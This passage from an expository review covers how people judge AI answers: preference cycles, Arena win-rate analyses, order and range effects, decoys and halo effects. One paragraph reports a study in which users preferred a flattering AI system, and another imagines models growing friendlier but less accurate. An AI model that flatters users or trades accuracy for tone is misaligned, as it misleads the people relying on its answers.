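| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |

No such mixture could produce shares of 90%, 90% and 60%. The last share means that 40% favor the third item over the first, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. Si applied a statistical version of the test to the snack data and to judgments of how similar images look. In both, differences between people explained the violations better than differences in how hard the pairs were to compare.

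Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model's scores can reproduce every majority preference only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that if at least three annotators rank the responses according to a particular random model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

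The simplest version of that model makes every ranking equally likely. Three annotators then have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle among three given responses. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triads, so we should expect about 9,000 cycles. Real annotators agree more than this, since most people rank a correct answer above gibberish. The theorem gives good reason to expect some cycles in any large set of responses, but it does not show how strong they are or whether they involve responses that differ much in quality.

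### One person with changing rankings

The same can happen with one person whose ranking changes from day to day. Someone who follows each of the three readers' rankings a third of the time will prefer A to B in 67% of their judgments of that pair, and likewise B to C and C to A. Their choices break the weak rule, although none of the three rankings is circular.

For this reason, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that violations of weak stochastic transitivity are not evidence of intransitive preferences. They asked instead whether a person's choices could come from a changing mixture of consistent rankings. With up to five items, this is possible exactly when, for every three items A, B and C, the shares of choices favoring A over B, B over C and C over A add up to between 1 and 2. They reconsidered data from Tversky and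 more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets collected to show intransitive choice were consistent with transitive preferences.

Michael Birnbaum objected the same year that shares are too crude for this test. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in half of their sessions, and the reverse in the other half. Every share is 50%, so the person passes, although their preferences were circular in every session. The test also assumes that repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful if people remember their answers or their tastes drift. Birnbaum proposed keeping each session's choices together and checking whether a circular pattern recurs when the person judges the same pairs again.

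Both objections seem right. The weak rule can classify people as inconsistent when they are always consistent, and the mixture test can miss people who never are. But this dispute about whether people are rational matters less for scaling. If a person's majority choices really form a cycle, fixed scale values with normal noise can't describe that person, whether the cause is circular preferences or a changing ranking.

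### Cycles in published win rates

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked the three rules in seven tables of win rates from human votes on AI models. The tables covered text, images, video, search and questions about pictures. All seven broke the strong rule, six broke the moderate rule, and four contained a majority cycle. One cycle was in the votes on picture questions, where Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

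Gharat and colleagues applied the rules to the raw win rates, some of which were very close to even. In one cycle among image generators, the three winning shares were 52%, 52% and 51%. It takes roughly 20,000 votes on a single pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 51% from 50%. Among three equally good models, chance alone produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and the image table included four nearly tied models. Finding cycles in four of the seven tables is therefore weak evidence that the majority preferences are really cyclic.

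A more robust finding is that in every table, one model beat all the others. The cycles were among lower-ranked models, so they would not have stopped anyone from naming a winner.

### Xing's test on Arena votes

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, used a test that allows for chance. It relies on the fact that log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model add along a chain, so they must sum to zero around any closed loop. In the three-response example, the log-odds are 0.10 for C over B, 1.15 for B over A and −0.62 for A over C. They sum to 0.63, so no set of scores fits them exactly.

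Xing split the pairwise log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a remainder, which he called cyclic. The cyclic share is the remainder's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. It is 100% for the three voters with opposing rankings and about 8% for the three responses, even though the majorities for those responses don't form a cycle. A positive cyclic share therefore counts against the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't show that any majority preferences are circular.

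Xing started with 57,477 Arena battles between 64 models, dropped ties, which were 31% of the total, and kept only pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Xing then simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, and the cyclic share averaged 2.5%. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

The result depended somewhat on which votes Xing counted:

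| Votes counted | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pairs with at least 50 votes, no ties | 0.046 |
| Pairs with at least 100 votes, no ties | 0.008 |
| Pairs with at least 200 votes, no ties | 0.008 |
| The same pairs as in the main test, ties as half wins | 0.06 |

When Xing counted ties as half wins and included pairs with few votes, the excess was no longer significant. He suggests that ties carry little information and dilute the pattern. That is plausible, but Arena has counted ties as half wins, and the evidence is borderline under that rule.

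The effect is also small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimated that using the best single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin toss.

### Differences that voters miss

Xing explains the excess by limited attention. In his model, the log-odds that a person picks one response over another are

η + β · (difference in quality)

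Here the difference is what the person would see after careful thought, β measures how much of it they notice, and η is any default tendency, such as favouring the first response. The Bradley–Terry model still holds if β is the same for every pair and η is zero, but if some differences are harder to notice than others, the log-odds no longer sum to zero around loops.

This can reverse a ranking even when the majority picks the better response in every pair. In an example based on Xing's, A is the best response, B is second and C is worst. A's advantages are subtle, so it beats each of the others in only 60% of votes. C's fault is obvious, so B beats it in 88% of votes. If people compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

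Xing does not consider the Arena result proof of this account. The votes come from many prompts and people, and pooling them can produce a cyclic remainder by itself, as in the three-voter example. The analysis also covers only the pairs that Arena chose to show. Bakshi and colleagues found extra decisiveness between related models, which would also leave a remainder.

The evidence by topic is mixed. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but with so few votes this could be chance (p = 0.088). The excess was smaller for creative prompts and absent for mathematics. Errors in mathematics are often hard to notice, so the attention account seems to predict an excess there too.

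More votes of the same kind would not settle the matter, because Xing proved that any set of qualities can fit any vote shares, given suitable values of η. He suggests recording how long people take to decide. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their choices alone gave almost no information about the size of the difference.

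### Models that allow cycles

A model can represent cycles if it gives each item more than one number. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, used a version with two scores, u and v:

log-odds that i beats j = ui·vj − vi·uj

If v is 1 for every item, this becomes ui − uj, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If three items are spaced evenly around a circle, with u and v as their coordinates, each beats the next by the same margin. A radius of about 0.9 reproduces the three voters' 67% majorities.

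Wang and colleagues run a leaderboard based on choices that people make while using two chat apps. When they fitted the two-score model, the values of v clustered near 1 for their own data and were more spread out for data from Chatbot Arena. They concluded from a plot of these values that preferences in the apps were more transitive, but v can also vary without any cycles. One app supplied 98% of their comparisons, so its users and topics may simply have been more alike than Arena's.

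The extra flexibility makes fitting harder. Software can reliably find the best Bradley–Terry scores because the model's log-likelihood is concave, which gives it a single peak. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no parametric model that can produce intransitive preferences has a concave log-likelihood. Their own model compares items on several independent scales, and the item that wins on most of them wins the comparison. With three scales, it can match any win rates among three items. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, keep ordinary scores and add only the few cycles that the data seem to require.

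Researchers have built similar models for training AI. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a general preference model, which gives each response a list of numbers and compares the lists in pairs, much like u and v. On data with cyclic preferences, it predicted nearly every choice correctly. A Bradley–Terry model can't, because it ranks the items, and any ranking of three items gets at least one choice in a cycle wrong. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. These models are useful only if their training judgments contain cycles strong enough to matter.

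On Arena, allowing for circular preferences seems to barely improve predictions. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model with four extra numbers per AI model and tested it on votes they had held back. None of the flexible models they tried reduced the average penalty per vote by more than 0.0002, compared with about 1.05 for the plain model. This doesn't contradict Xing, because a departure from the Bradley–Terry model can be real and still be too small, or too hard to learn from the available votes, to improve predictions.

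These tests used win rates between whole models, and cycles could be stronger among responses to a single prompt. A developer who expects cycles can use Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a single reward score. It trains a model to produce responses that people would prefer to those of a rival model trained the same way. Liu and colleagues proved that the result is a mixture of responses when no single response beats all the others. With the three readers, the model would give each of A, B and C a third of the time. Training on a reward score tends to settle on one response if carried to its limit. Nash learning also settles on one response if it beats all the others, as one model did in each of Gharat and colleagues' tables.

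### Cycles within one annotator

None of these studies of AI outputs measured whether individual people make circular choices. All the human votes they analysed were pooled over many people. An Arena voter usually sees only one pair of answers to a prompt, and a cycle needs at least three pairs. Users of Wang and colleagues' apps sometimes see three responses, but they only pick the best one, which can't reveal a cycle.

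To look for cycles in one person's preferences, researchers would need that person to compare every pair among several responses to one prompt, at least twice. Five responses require ten judgments per round. A second round, which Birnbaum recommended, would show whether the same triads are circular again. If they are not, indecision is the more likely cause.

Tversky's gambles suggest which AI responses might produce circular preferences. Suppose a developer releases five versions of a model, each slightly friendlier and slightly less accurate than the one before. Readers may not notice the small loss of accuracy between neighbouring versions, so they choose by tone and prefer each new version to its predecessor. But the loss between the first and fifth versions may be large enough to notice, and readers may prefer the first. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one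 would then see four improvements but end up with a model that people like less than the original. Comparing the fifth version directly with the first would reveal the problem.

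## How order, earlier items and other options change a judgment

In the models described so far, a judge's impressions of a response scatter around a fixed scale value. A context effect shifts the centre of that scatter, so the same response seems better or worse on average because of its place in the pair, what the judge read earlier or which other options were available. Collecting more votes under the same conditions doesn't average out the shift, because it affects all of them.

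### The first weight and the second

In 1860 Gustav Fechner reported that the order in which a person lifts two weights affects which one seems heavier. Psychologists named this the time-order error, and according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*, they have since found it in hearing, vision and taste. The direction of the error can change with the time between the two items. In 1923 Wolfgang Köhler had people compare the loudness of two clicks. They tended to judge the earlier click louder when the gap was 1.5 seconds, but the later one louder when it was about 6 seconds.

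One explanation is that the memory of the earlier stimulus drifts toward the average of the stimuli the person has recently judged. *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* suggests a simpler possibility, that on some trials people use the average in place of a stimulus they no longer remember well. Either way, people treat a loud first tone as softer than it was and a soft one as louder. *Time-order-errors and duration ranges in the Episodic Temporal Generalization task* reports that when people compared the lengths of very short sounds, the error was absent from an experiment with few trials but appeared in one with more. This fits the idea of a pull toward the average, perhaps because listeners first had to learn what lengths were typical.

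The psychologist Åke Hellström put the idea into an equation, given here as in *Duration discrimination*:

D = [w1X1 + (1 − w1)R1] − [w2X2 + (1 − w2)R2] + b

X1 and X2 are the judge's impressions of the two stimuli in order of presentation, and R1 and R2 are reference levels, roughly what the judge has come to expect. The weights w1 and w2 determine how much each impression counts relative to its reference level, and b is a constant bias. If D is positive, the judge says the first stimulus is greater.

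For two equal stimuli with the same reference level, the equation reduces to

D = (w1 − w2)(X − R) + b

Suppose a judge reads two equally good essays, both 2 units above the reference level, and gives the earlier one a weight of 0.7 and the later one 0.9. With b at zero, D averages −0.4. If the impressions have dispersions of 1 and no correlation, the standard deviation of D is √(0.7² + 0.9²), or 1.14, so the judge prefers the earlier essay only 36% of the time. If both essays are instead 2 units below the reference level, the judge prefers the earlier one 64% of the time, so the advantage of coming last can become a disadvantage when the material is weak.

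Unequal weights also make a judge more sensitive to changes in the item in one position than in the other. In the example, improving the later essay by one unit moves D by 0.9, while improving the earlier one by the same amount moves it by 0.7. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020) studied this difference in sensitivity with pairs of time intervals in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*. They also distinguish errors of perception from biases of judgment. A person who clicks on the left-hand answer whenever they are unsure has a bias of judgment, even if an answer's position doesn't affect how good it looks to them.

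If the two weights are equal, only the constant b remains, and it enters Thurstone's law as an addition to the distance:

P(first preferred) = Φ((S1 − S2 + b) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gap. The Bradley–Terry model similarly adds a constant, in its own units, to the difference between the scores. If essay A lies one unit above essay B, both dispersions are 1, and b is 0.2, A wins 80% of comparisons when it comes first and 71% when it comes second. If A always came first, Case V would estimate the distance as 1.2 instead of 1. Experimenters counterbalance the order because, if each essay comes first half the time, A wins 75.8% overall, almost the same as the 76% it would win without the bias.

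### Where people see an AI answer

Arena shows its two answers side by side, and people may read them in either order or jump between them. A preference for the left answer could come from reading it first or from a habit of clicking on that side. The term Arena added for the left-hand advantage works like b. Position bias therefore also occurs when people judge AI answers, though other studies suggest it is usually small.

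In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses, with no option to call a tie. After their verdicts were combined, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, so Response 2 won 53% of the tasks that had an overall winner. The gap was widest among slight preferences, where Response 2 won 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 won 14.8%. A constant bias should show most there, because it can tip only close comparisons.

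Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have been more impressed by the response they saw later, but also that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings favoured Response 2 by about as much, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, since position could affect the ratings too. Votes in a single fixed order cannot separate b from a difference in quality.

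*PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI evaluators across several languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the sides reversed and found that people's verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. This limits how large a bias toward one side could be. Even if every changed verdict came from someone who favoured the same side both times, 10% of such verdicts would raise that side's share of wins only from 50% to 55%.

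The French government's comparison site, compar:IA, randomly places answers on the left or right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that the left-hand answer won exactly half the decisive votes when the site had generated both answers afresh. But those votes came from a set of only 363 that also included other kinds of pairs, and even if all 363 had been for freshly generated pairs, the true share could have been anywhere from about 45% to 55%.

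AI judges are a poor guide to the size of the order effect in people. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested five judges on 729 pairs of images. When the image that human annotators preferred came first, each judge picked it more often than when it came second, by 7 to 43 percentage points depending on the judge.

### An answer that appears all at once

The same French site provides evidence of a much larger effect of presentation. To save money, compar:IA sometimes replayed an answer the same model had already given to the same prompt. A fresh answer typically appeared piece by piece over 4.3 seconds, whereas a replay typically filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds. The site chose at random whether to show a visitor a replay or a fresh answer.

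Replays won 22% of 474 decisive votes against fresh answers. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received votes both as replays and as fresh answers. These texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Under Case V, this difference would correspond to a drop in quality of about one dispersion. Voters explained their choices by the content. They were 21 percentage points less likely to call a replay complete than a fresh answer, and 13 points more likely to call it superficial.

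Part of the penalty for replays could be an order effect. A replay was ready to read while the other answer was still appearing, so many visitors probably read it first. Thumbs-up reactions to individual answers help to check this. When both answers were fresh, each received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay. Reading order or contrast with the neighbouring answer might therefore account for about half of the penalty, since the rest remained even when both answers arrived at once.

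### The same item in a weak set and a strong one

In 1958 Muzafer Sherif, Daniel Taub and Carl Hovland asked people to sort weights of 55 to 141 grams into six categories. When people were also given a 141-gram reference weight to lift, they judged the other weights heavier than before. This shift toward the context is called assimilation. When the reference weight was much heavier, up to 347 grams, they judged the same weights lighter, which is called contrast.

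Harry Helson explained contrast by proposing that people judge how heavy, bright or good an item is relative to an adaptation level. This level is a weighted average of what they are judging now, its background and what they have experienced before. When better items raise the level, an item that hasn't changed seems worse.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) replaced the average with two other quantities, an item's position within the range and its rank:

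judgment = w · R + (1 − w) · F

R = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Here x is the item's value, N is the number of items, and ranks count up from the worst. The weight w is often close to one half. Suppose a response with a quality of 60 appears in two sets of five, and people rate every response from 1 to 5. Multiplying the judgment by 4 and adding 1 converts it to that scale:

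| | Weak set | Strong set |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities | 20, 30, 40, **60**, 80 | 40, **60**, 80, 90, 100 |
| Average quality | 46 | 74 |
| R | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Predicted rating | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The same response is rated more than a point and a half lower in the strong set than in the weak one. Helson's theory also predicts a drop, because the response is 14 above the average of the weak set and 14 below the average of the strong one. The theories disagree about a set such as 0, 55, 56, 59 and 60. Its average is 46, the same as the weak set's, so a simple version of Helson's theory predicts the same rating in both. Parducci's formula gives the response a 5, because it is the best in the set.

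In both sets in the table, the response is better than the one at 40 and worse than the one at 80. So a judge choosing between two of these responses should pick the same winner in either set, even though the ratings change.

### Poulton's catalogue

The psychologist Christopher Poulton collected such distortions in *Bias in Quantifying Judgements* (1989). His list includes these:

| Bias | What people do |
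|---|---|
| Contraction | Avoid the ends of the scale, so low values come out too high and high values too low |
| Range equalizing | Spread the items over the whole scale, however similar they are |
| Centring | Match the middle of the set to the middle of the scale |
| Stimulus spacing | Rate the items as if they were evenly spaced |
| Stimulus frequency | Use more of the scale for the levels that occur most often |
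| Logarithmic response | Take larger steps once the numbers gain a digit, such as 8, 9, 10, 20, 30 |
| Transfer | Carry habits over from an earlier task |

Parducci's R and F describe the range and frequency biases in one formula. Contraction is harder to recognize. *ODAQ* (2024), a study of audio quality, attributes the lack of averages near the ends of its 100-point scale to contraction, noting that the lowest average was 10.6. Ordinary disagreement among listeners would also keep averages away from the ends, since an average can be zero only if every listener gives a zero.

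People rating computer-generated speech equalize ranges, meaning that they spread their scores across the scale even when the samples vary less in quality. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 systems that listeners had rated from 1 to 5, including recordings of natural speech. They then ran new tests with only the best half of the systems, the best quarter, and so on down to the best 11. One system scored 1.28 points lower among the best 11 than it had among all 187. In the original test, nobody had given any sample from these 11 systems a 1, but many listeners did when the weaker systems were removed.

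The new tests used different listeners, which may explain part of the drop. It probably doesn't explain why the largest drops were among the systems ranked lowest in each new test, while the best systems kept their scores or gained slightly. Listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. The narrower range also helped distinguish the top 11 systems, with 25 statistically significant differences among them compared with two in the original test.

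Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the average rating of one well-known system, Tacotron 2, fell from 4.53 in a 2018 study to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The studies differed in many ways, but stronger competitors in the later studies would produce the same decline. Range effects probably also influence ratings of written AI answers when people rate them one at a time, though a direct test would need people to rate the same answers among weak answers and among strong ones.

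### Rising standards on Arena

The closest thing to such a test is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), by the same three researchers who analysed the replayed answers. It measures how often Arena voters rejected both answers as bad, using 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. These rejections averaged 17.1% of votes over the whole period, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes both early and late for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

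Voters did not become worse at choosing between the answers. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes was flat. It had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes, so choices were not perfectly stable throughout. Still, this is roughly what adaptation-level theory predicts. If A is the adaptation level and the judge sees each answer relative to it, then

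(X1 − A) − (X2 − A) = X1 − X2

and A drops out of the comparison. It doesn't drop out when the judge must decide whether either answer is good enough.

Harder prompts could explain some of the rise. The data contain no text, so Chen and colleagues could control only for recorded features such as language, topic and difficulty. But rejections also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts. A change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise either, because rejections rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same internet address. People who first voted later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

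The study therefore gives strong evidence that voters became harder to satisfy, but weaker evidence about why. Better models may have raised voters' adaptation level, or voters may have learned to spot mistakes they used to miss. The average quality of models on Arena rose almost in a straight line over the period, so any other steady change would fit the data equally well.

### From one item to the next

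An adaptation level built up over months differs from the effect of the item a person has just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for the short-term effect in three crowdsourced datasets and found that a low-quality item could push the next score either up or down. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes measuring this effect with a statistical model that gives each grader a coefficient for how the quality of the last item affects their severity on the next. A positive coefficient means contrast and a negative one means assimilation. One panel can contain graders of both kinds, whose effects might cancel out in the average.

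Annotators sometimes notice that earlier items affect their ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after reading several highly subjective texts, felt they tended to rate the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have. In a small study of feedback on robots, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people rated a cute robot's cuteness at 4.29 when they saw it after an ordinary one and 3.71 when they saw it first. They rated the ordinary robot at 2.43 after the cute one and 3.14 when it came first. Both differences are consistent with a contrast effect, but the sample was so small that they could easily be due to chance.

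On Arena, Chen and colleagues found no such contrast. The site chooses which models a voter sees, so the researchers could check whether meeting a strong model in one battle made people more likely to reject both answers in the next. The rejection rate changed by −0.11 percentage points for each additional 100 rating points of the better model in the previous battle, with a standard error of 0.09. When they compared each voter only with themselves, the change was −0.25 points, a slight assimilation.

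This is good evidence against a large carry-over effect on rejections. But a model's rating only partly predicts the quality of the particular answer someone saw, so the effect of a good previous answer could be several times larger than these figures. The test also doesn't measure carry-over in which of the two answers people prefer. Arena's voters favoured the company whose model they had just been talking to, which may be a carry-over of that kind. They may have grown used to its style, or they may have chosen that company's model because they already liked it.

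Fatigue during a session can also change judgments. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and agreement among the annotators fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The result may not generalize, because there were only three annotators and one of them showed a weak trend. *Cascading Biases* (2022) found no sign of fatigue among crowdworkers who wrote reading-comprehension questions. Their use of shortcuts, such as working unusually fast, had almost no correlation with how many questions they had already written.

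Neither task involved comparing AI answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing training data for the effects of strain on annotators, and warns that checking a reward model against other judgments from the same strained annotators would not reveal those effects. Fatigue is plausible in people who compare AI answers, since the texts are long and the work is repetitive, but these studies don't measure it. A researcher could measure it by showing annotators the same pairs early and late in a session, and varying which pairs each annotator sees early.

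### When a third option changes the choice

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect. They asked students to choose among products such as beers, each described on two attributes. One beer was cheaper and the other was better. They then added a decoy that was no better than one of the beers, the target, on either attribute and worse on at least one. The decoy was not worse than the competing beer on both attributes. Almost nobody chose the decoy, but its presence made students more likely to choose the target.

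In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky showed with real objects that adding a worse option can lead more people to choose a similar, better one. They offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share who took the elegant pen rose to 46%.

This is harder to reconcile with Thurstone's approach than Debreu's example, in which adding a second recording of the same symphony mostly drew choices away from the first. Correlated impressions can explain Debreu's pattern but not a rise in the target's share. If people pick whichever option seems best at the moment, they choose the target from the larger set only when it seems better than both the competitor and the decoy. On those occasions they would also have chosen it over the competitor alone, so adding the decoy can't raise the target's share. Economists call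 this rule regularity. It holds for any dispersions and correlations, as long as the decoy doesn't change how people see the other options.

In the compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, people become more likely to choose an option when a new alternative puts it in the middle. The effect doesn't require a decoy that is clearly worse. In another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When the choice also included a $470 model, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Simonson thought people pick the option they can most easily justify, and he found both effects were stronger when people expected to explain their choice to others.

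### Do the effects need numbers?

In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that the attraction effect may be largely limited to options described in numbers. The effect usually disappeared in their experiments when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a quality score. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported similar failures the same year. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires certain conditions. For example, people must notice that the decoy is worse than the target, and they must not already strongly prefer one of the two main options.

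Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, side with the reply and say the effect replicates consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. They also cite a 1999 experiment in which people chose between job candidates seen on video and showed the attraction effect even without numerical data. That result and the pens suggest that the effect doesn't require numbers. But if it appears only when the decoy is obviously inferior, it may be uncommon in ordinary choices.

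Some decoys have the opposite effect and make the competitor more popular, which *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) calls the repulsion effect. It also cites evidence that such effects weaken in larger or more complex sets. AI answers come without quality scores, and readers may need minutes to see that one long answer is worse than another in every respect. Obvious decoys can still occur, for example when a model produces one complete answer and another that is almost the same but breaks off halfway. The complete answer may then gain an unfair advantage over a good answer of a different kind.

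None of these experiments tested whether people choosing among AI answers show the attraction or compromise effect. The nearest human evidence is from PRISM, but it concerns a different effect, in which similar answers take choices from each other, and it shows only one clear case. A direct test would have one group choose between two answers and another group choose among the same two and a truncated copy of one. The test would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one for the pens.

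Experiments with AI judges can suggest which effects to look for in human judgments. Valkanova and Yordanov asked two older OpenAI models to choose between job candidates in six occupations. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, another had six and three, and a third, the decoy, had two and five. Adding the decoy nearly always made the models more likely to choose the candidate who was better than the decoy on both counts.

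An experiment with options described in words gave the opposite result. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added categories to the lists from which an AI model chose a label for a text. A category similar to an existing one drew choices away from it, as in Debreu's example, and Bakshi and colleagues found the same tendency when AI judges chose among three answers. The contrast resembles Frederick, Lee and Baskin's claim about people, but the tasks and models differed in too many other ways to show that the use of numbers caused it.

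### What remains when there are only two answers

When judges compare only two answers, there is no third answer on the screen to cause an attraction or compromise effect. This is an advantage over asking people to pick the best of several. But the order of the two answers and the judges' memory of earlier comparisons can still affect the vote.

Adaptation cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both answers equally, and a recent model of how people compare durations implies that it may not. In *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, the judge compares the later stimulus not with the earlier one itself but with an internal reference, I:

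I(now) = g · I(before) + (1 − g) · X1

The weight g, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reference that comes from previous trials. If g is 0.3, 70% of the reference comes from the current pair's earlier stimulus and 30% from previous trials. Only the earlier stimulus is combined with previous trials in this way.

Suppose a judge reads AI answers one after the other and compares them in this way. Two new answers each have a quality of 1 and a dispersion of 1. If previous answers left the reference at 2, the judge compares the later answer with an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 and prefers the earlier answer about 60% of the time. If previous answers left the reference at 0, the average is 0.7 and the judge prefers the earlier answer about 40% of the time. A fixed b could not describe this judge, because the bias depends on the history. No one has tested whether people carry over earlier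 AI answers in this way. When two answers are side by side, people can reread both, which should weaken the effect.

Answers from an earlier comparison might act as decoys. Valkanova and Yordanov describe experiments on the phantom decoy effect, in which people see an attractive option that they cannot choose, and it still changes their choice between the others. An annotator who compares several answers to one prompt, two at a time, is in a similar position, because they may still remember answers from the previous pair that they can no longer choose. Someone who has just compared a complete answer with its truncated copy might then favour the complete answer over an unrelated rival. To test this, a researcher could give half the annotators that comparison first and the other half an irrelevant one, then ask everyone to choose between the complete answer and the rival.

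## The question asked and the answers allowed

Thurstone wrote in 1927 that the "first requirement," before judges compare anything, is to specify what they are judging. He noted in *Psychophysical Analysis* that handwriting specimens would rank differently if people judged legibility or letter size instead of general excellence. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value* he added that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, just as counting a table's legs doesn't describe the whole table. He applied this to artistic merit too. In his view, anyone who asks judges to arrange landscape pictures by merit assumes that merit forms a single line, even if the judges object.

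The question "Which answer is better?" doesn't specify an attribute, and questions about specific attributes produce different rankings. Petrova and colleagues asked participants five questions about each pair of models, covering task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five. But Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and eighth on communication style, and Magistral Medium ranked second on how smoothly the conversation went and twelfth on trust and safety.

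People also called ties far more often on some questions than on others: in 10% of cases when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. The participants had chosen their own topics and were mostly looking for information, so many conversations probably gave them no basis for comparing the models' ethics, however precise the question.

The purpose named in a question also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a flattering AI system, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that the system they picked had understood them best, but no more likely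 to say that it had given the most useful advice. A developer who treated those choices as judgments of advice would therefore misinterpret them.

### One impression behind several answers

Asking about accuracy, clarity and style separately works only if people can judge them separately. In 1920 Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. He attributed this to a "halo", a general impression that influenced every rating. A reader who enjoys an answer's tone may likewise judge it more accurate. If so, the separate questions measure much the same impression.

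*TN-Eval* (2025) may contain an example of a halo effect. Experts rated therapy notes for completeness, conciseness and faithfulness to the session, and scored AI-written notes above human-written ones on all three. When the experts instead used a rubric of smaller, more objective checks, the human notes scored higher on faithfulness, and pairs of experts agreed more closely. A halo effect would explain the change, since fluent writing can make a note seem faithful until someone checks it line by line. But the rubric also changed what counted as faithful, which could have reversed the order without any halo effect.

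Petrova and colleagues' participants named an overall winner nine times out of ten, but in most cases they called a tie on trust and safety. This is evidence against a very strong halo effect. If their overall preference had decided their other answers, they would have picked the same model on trust and safety too.

The order of the questions might reduce the problem. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) had more than 1,900 people in India compare computer-generated speech in ten languages. Listeners heard two recordings of a sentence, then chose one of them, "both good" or "both bad". The software locked this choice before showing six detailed questions about qualities such as pronunciation, expressiveness and background noise. Anand and colleagues wanted to capture listeners' immediate judgment and stop them from rationalizing it afterwards.

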